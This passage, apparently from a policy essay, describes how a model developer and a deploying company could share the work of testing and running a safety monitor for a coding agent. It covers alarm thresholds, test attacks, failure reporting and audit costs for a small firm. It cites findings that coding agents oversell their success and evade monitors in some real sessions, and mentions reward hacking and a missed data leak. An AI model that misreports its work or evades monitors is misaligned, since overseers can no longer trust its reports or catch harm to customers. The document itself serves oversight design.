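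### One division of duties for a coding agent

For the software company with the coding agent, a reasonable division would be:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Supply common attacks for testing | Developer |
| Supply cases that involve local tools and rules | Company |
| Supply harmless tasks | Company |
| Set the threshold | Company, within limits set by the developer |
| Pay for reading alarms | Company, except for the gravest misuse, which the developer reviews |
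| Retest after a model update | Developer before release, then the company on its harmless tasks |
| Report failures | Company to developer, then developer to all customers |
| Check the developer's figures and procedures | Outside evaluator, at least once a year |

The company should pay for reading most alarms because it also sets the threshold. If the developer paid, the company could set a very low threshold and leave the developer to cover the false alarms. When the monitor's misses harm other people, the company is tempted to set the threshold too high, so the developer needs to cap it.

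Suppose the developer is preparing a new model. Before release, its engineers test the monitor on 60 simulated database deletions. It catches 31, down from 50 with the old model, so they retrain it until it catches 51. The deploying company then reruns 300 harmless tasks on the new version and gets 12 false alarms instead of 3. It raises the threshold slightly, then reruns both the developer's attacks and its own to check that the monitor still catches nearly as many.

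In May the agent sends a customer list to the wrong address, and the monitor misses it. The company reports this to the developer, which has received one similar report from each of five other companies. All six companies recently connected the same file-sharing tool. The developer warns every customer that uses the tool and adds the six cases to its tests. At the end of the year, an outside evaluator checks whether the warning went out promptly and tests the monitor with attacks the developer has never seen.

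The arrangement fails if the company doesn't notice the misdirected list, so the developer should also pay for audits of unflagged sessions at a sample of consenting customers, chosen to include both small and large firms. This would be much like the proposed network of sentinel hospitals.

### A firm with twelve programmers

Now suppose the company has twelve programmers and no security or machine-learning specialists. Each programmer gives the agent ten tasks a day, for a total of 120.

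Setting a threshold is feasible. Certifying a false-alarm rate of 1% per task requires 299 independent harmless tasks. The firm produces that many in two and a half days, but it should spread the sample over a month to include different kinds of work. If the developer supplies a program that scores the tasks and suggests a threshold, a programmer only has to read the highest-scoring ones. At a 1% rate, the firm would get about 1.2 false alarms a day, which would take about six minutes to read at five minutes each.

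The firm could also collect real examples of common misbehavior. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents overselling their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and of monitor evasion in a similar share. If the same rate held here, counting each task as a session, the firm would have 59 cases of overselling in about 25 working days. To find them all, however, it would have to spend almost 250 hours reading 2,950 transcripts.

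An AI auditor could reduce the work. The best auditors for reward hacking detect 98% of cases and wrongly flag 5% of clean transcripts. An auditor that performed as well here would flag about 200 of the 2,950 transcripts, and a person could read those in 17 hours. The firm could then see how many of the confirmed cases its monitor had caught. This would overstate the monitor's detection rate if the auditor and the monitor tend to miss the same cases.

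The firm can't realistically measure how well the monitor detects real cases of data theft or sabotage, so it has to rely on the developer's test attacks and on an outsider's check of the developer's figures. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amended European law reduces documentation duties for small firms, but less paperwork doesn't give them any test cases.

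Small firms could share a specialist through a trade association or the consultancy that manages their computers. The specialist could run the same attacks at 50 firms, write a few cases for each firm's own tools and compare the results. Independent hospitals might benefit from a similar arrangement. Hospitals that belong to a system test at a higher rate, but that could be because they have more money as much as because they share staff.

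Someone at the firm still has to answer the alarms, because an outside specialist may not know whether a programmer meant to delete a database. If nobody has six minutes a day for this, the firm should take away the agent's access to the customer database and let it work on a copy with invented data.
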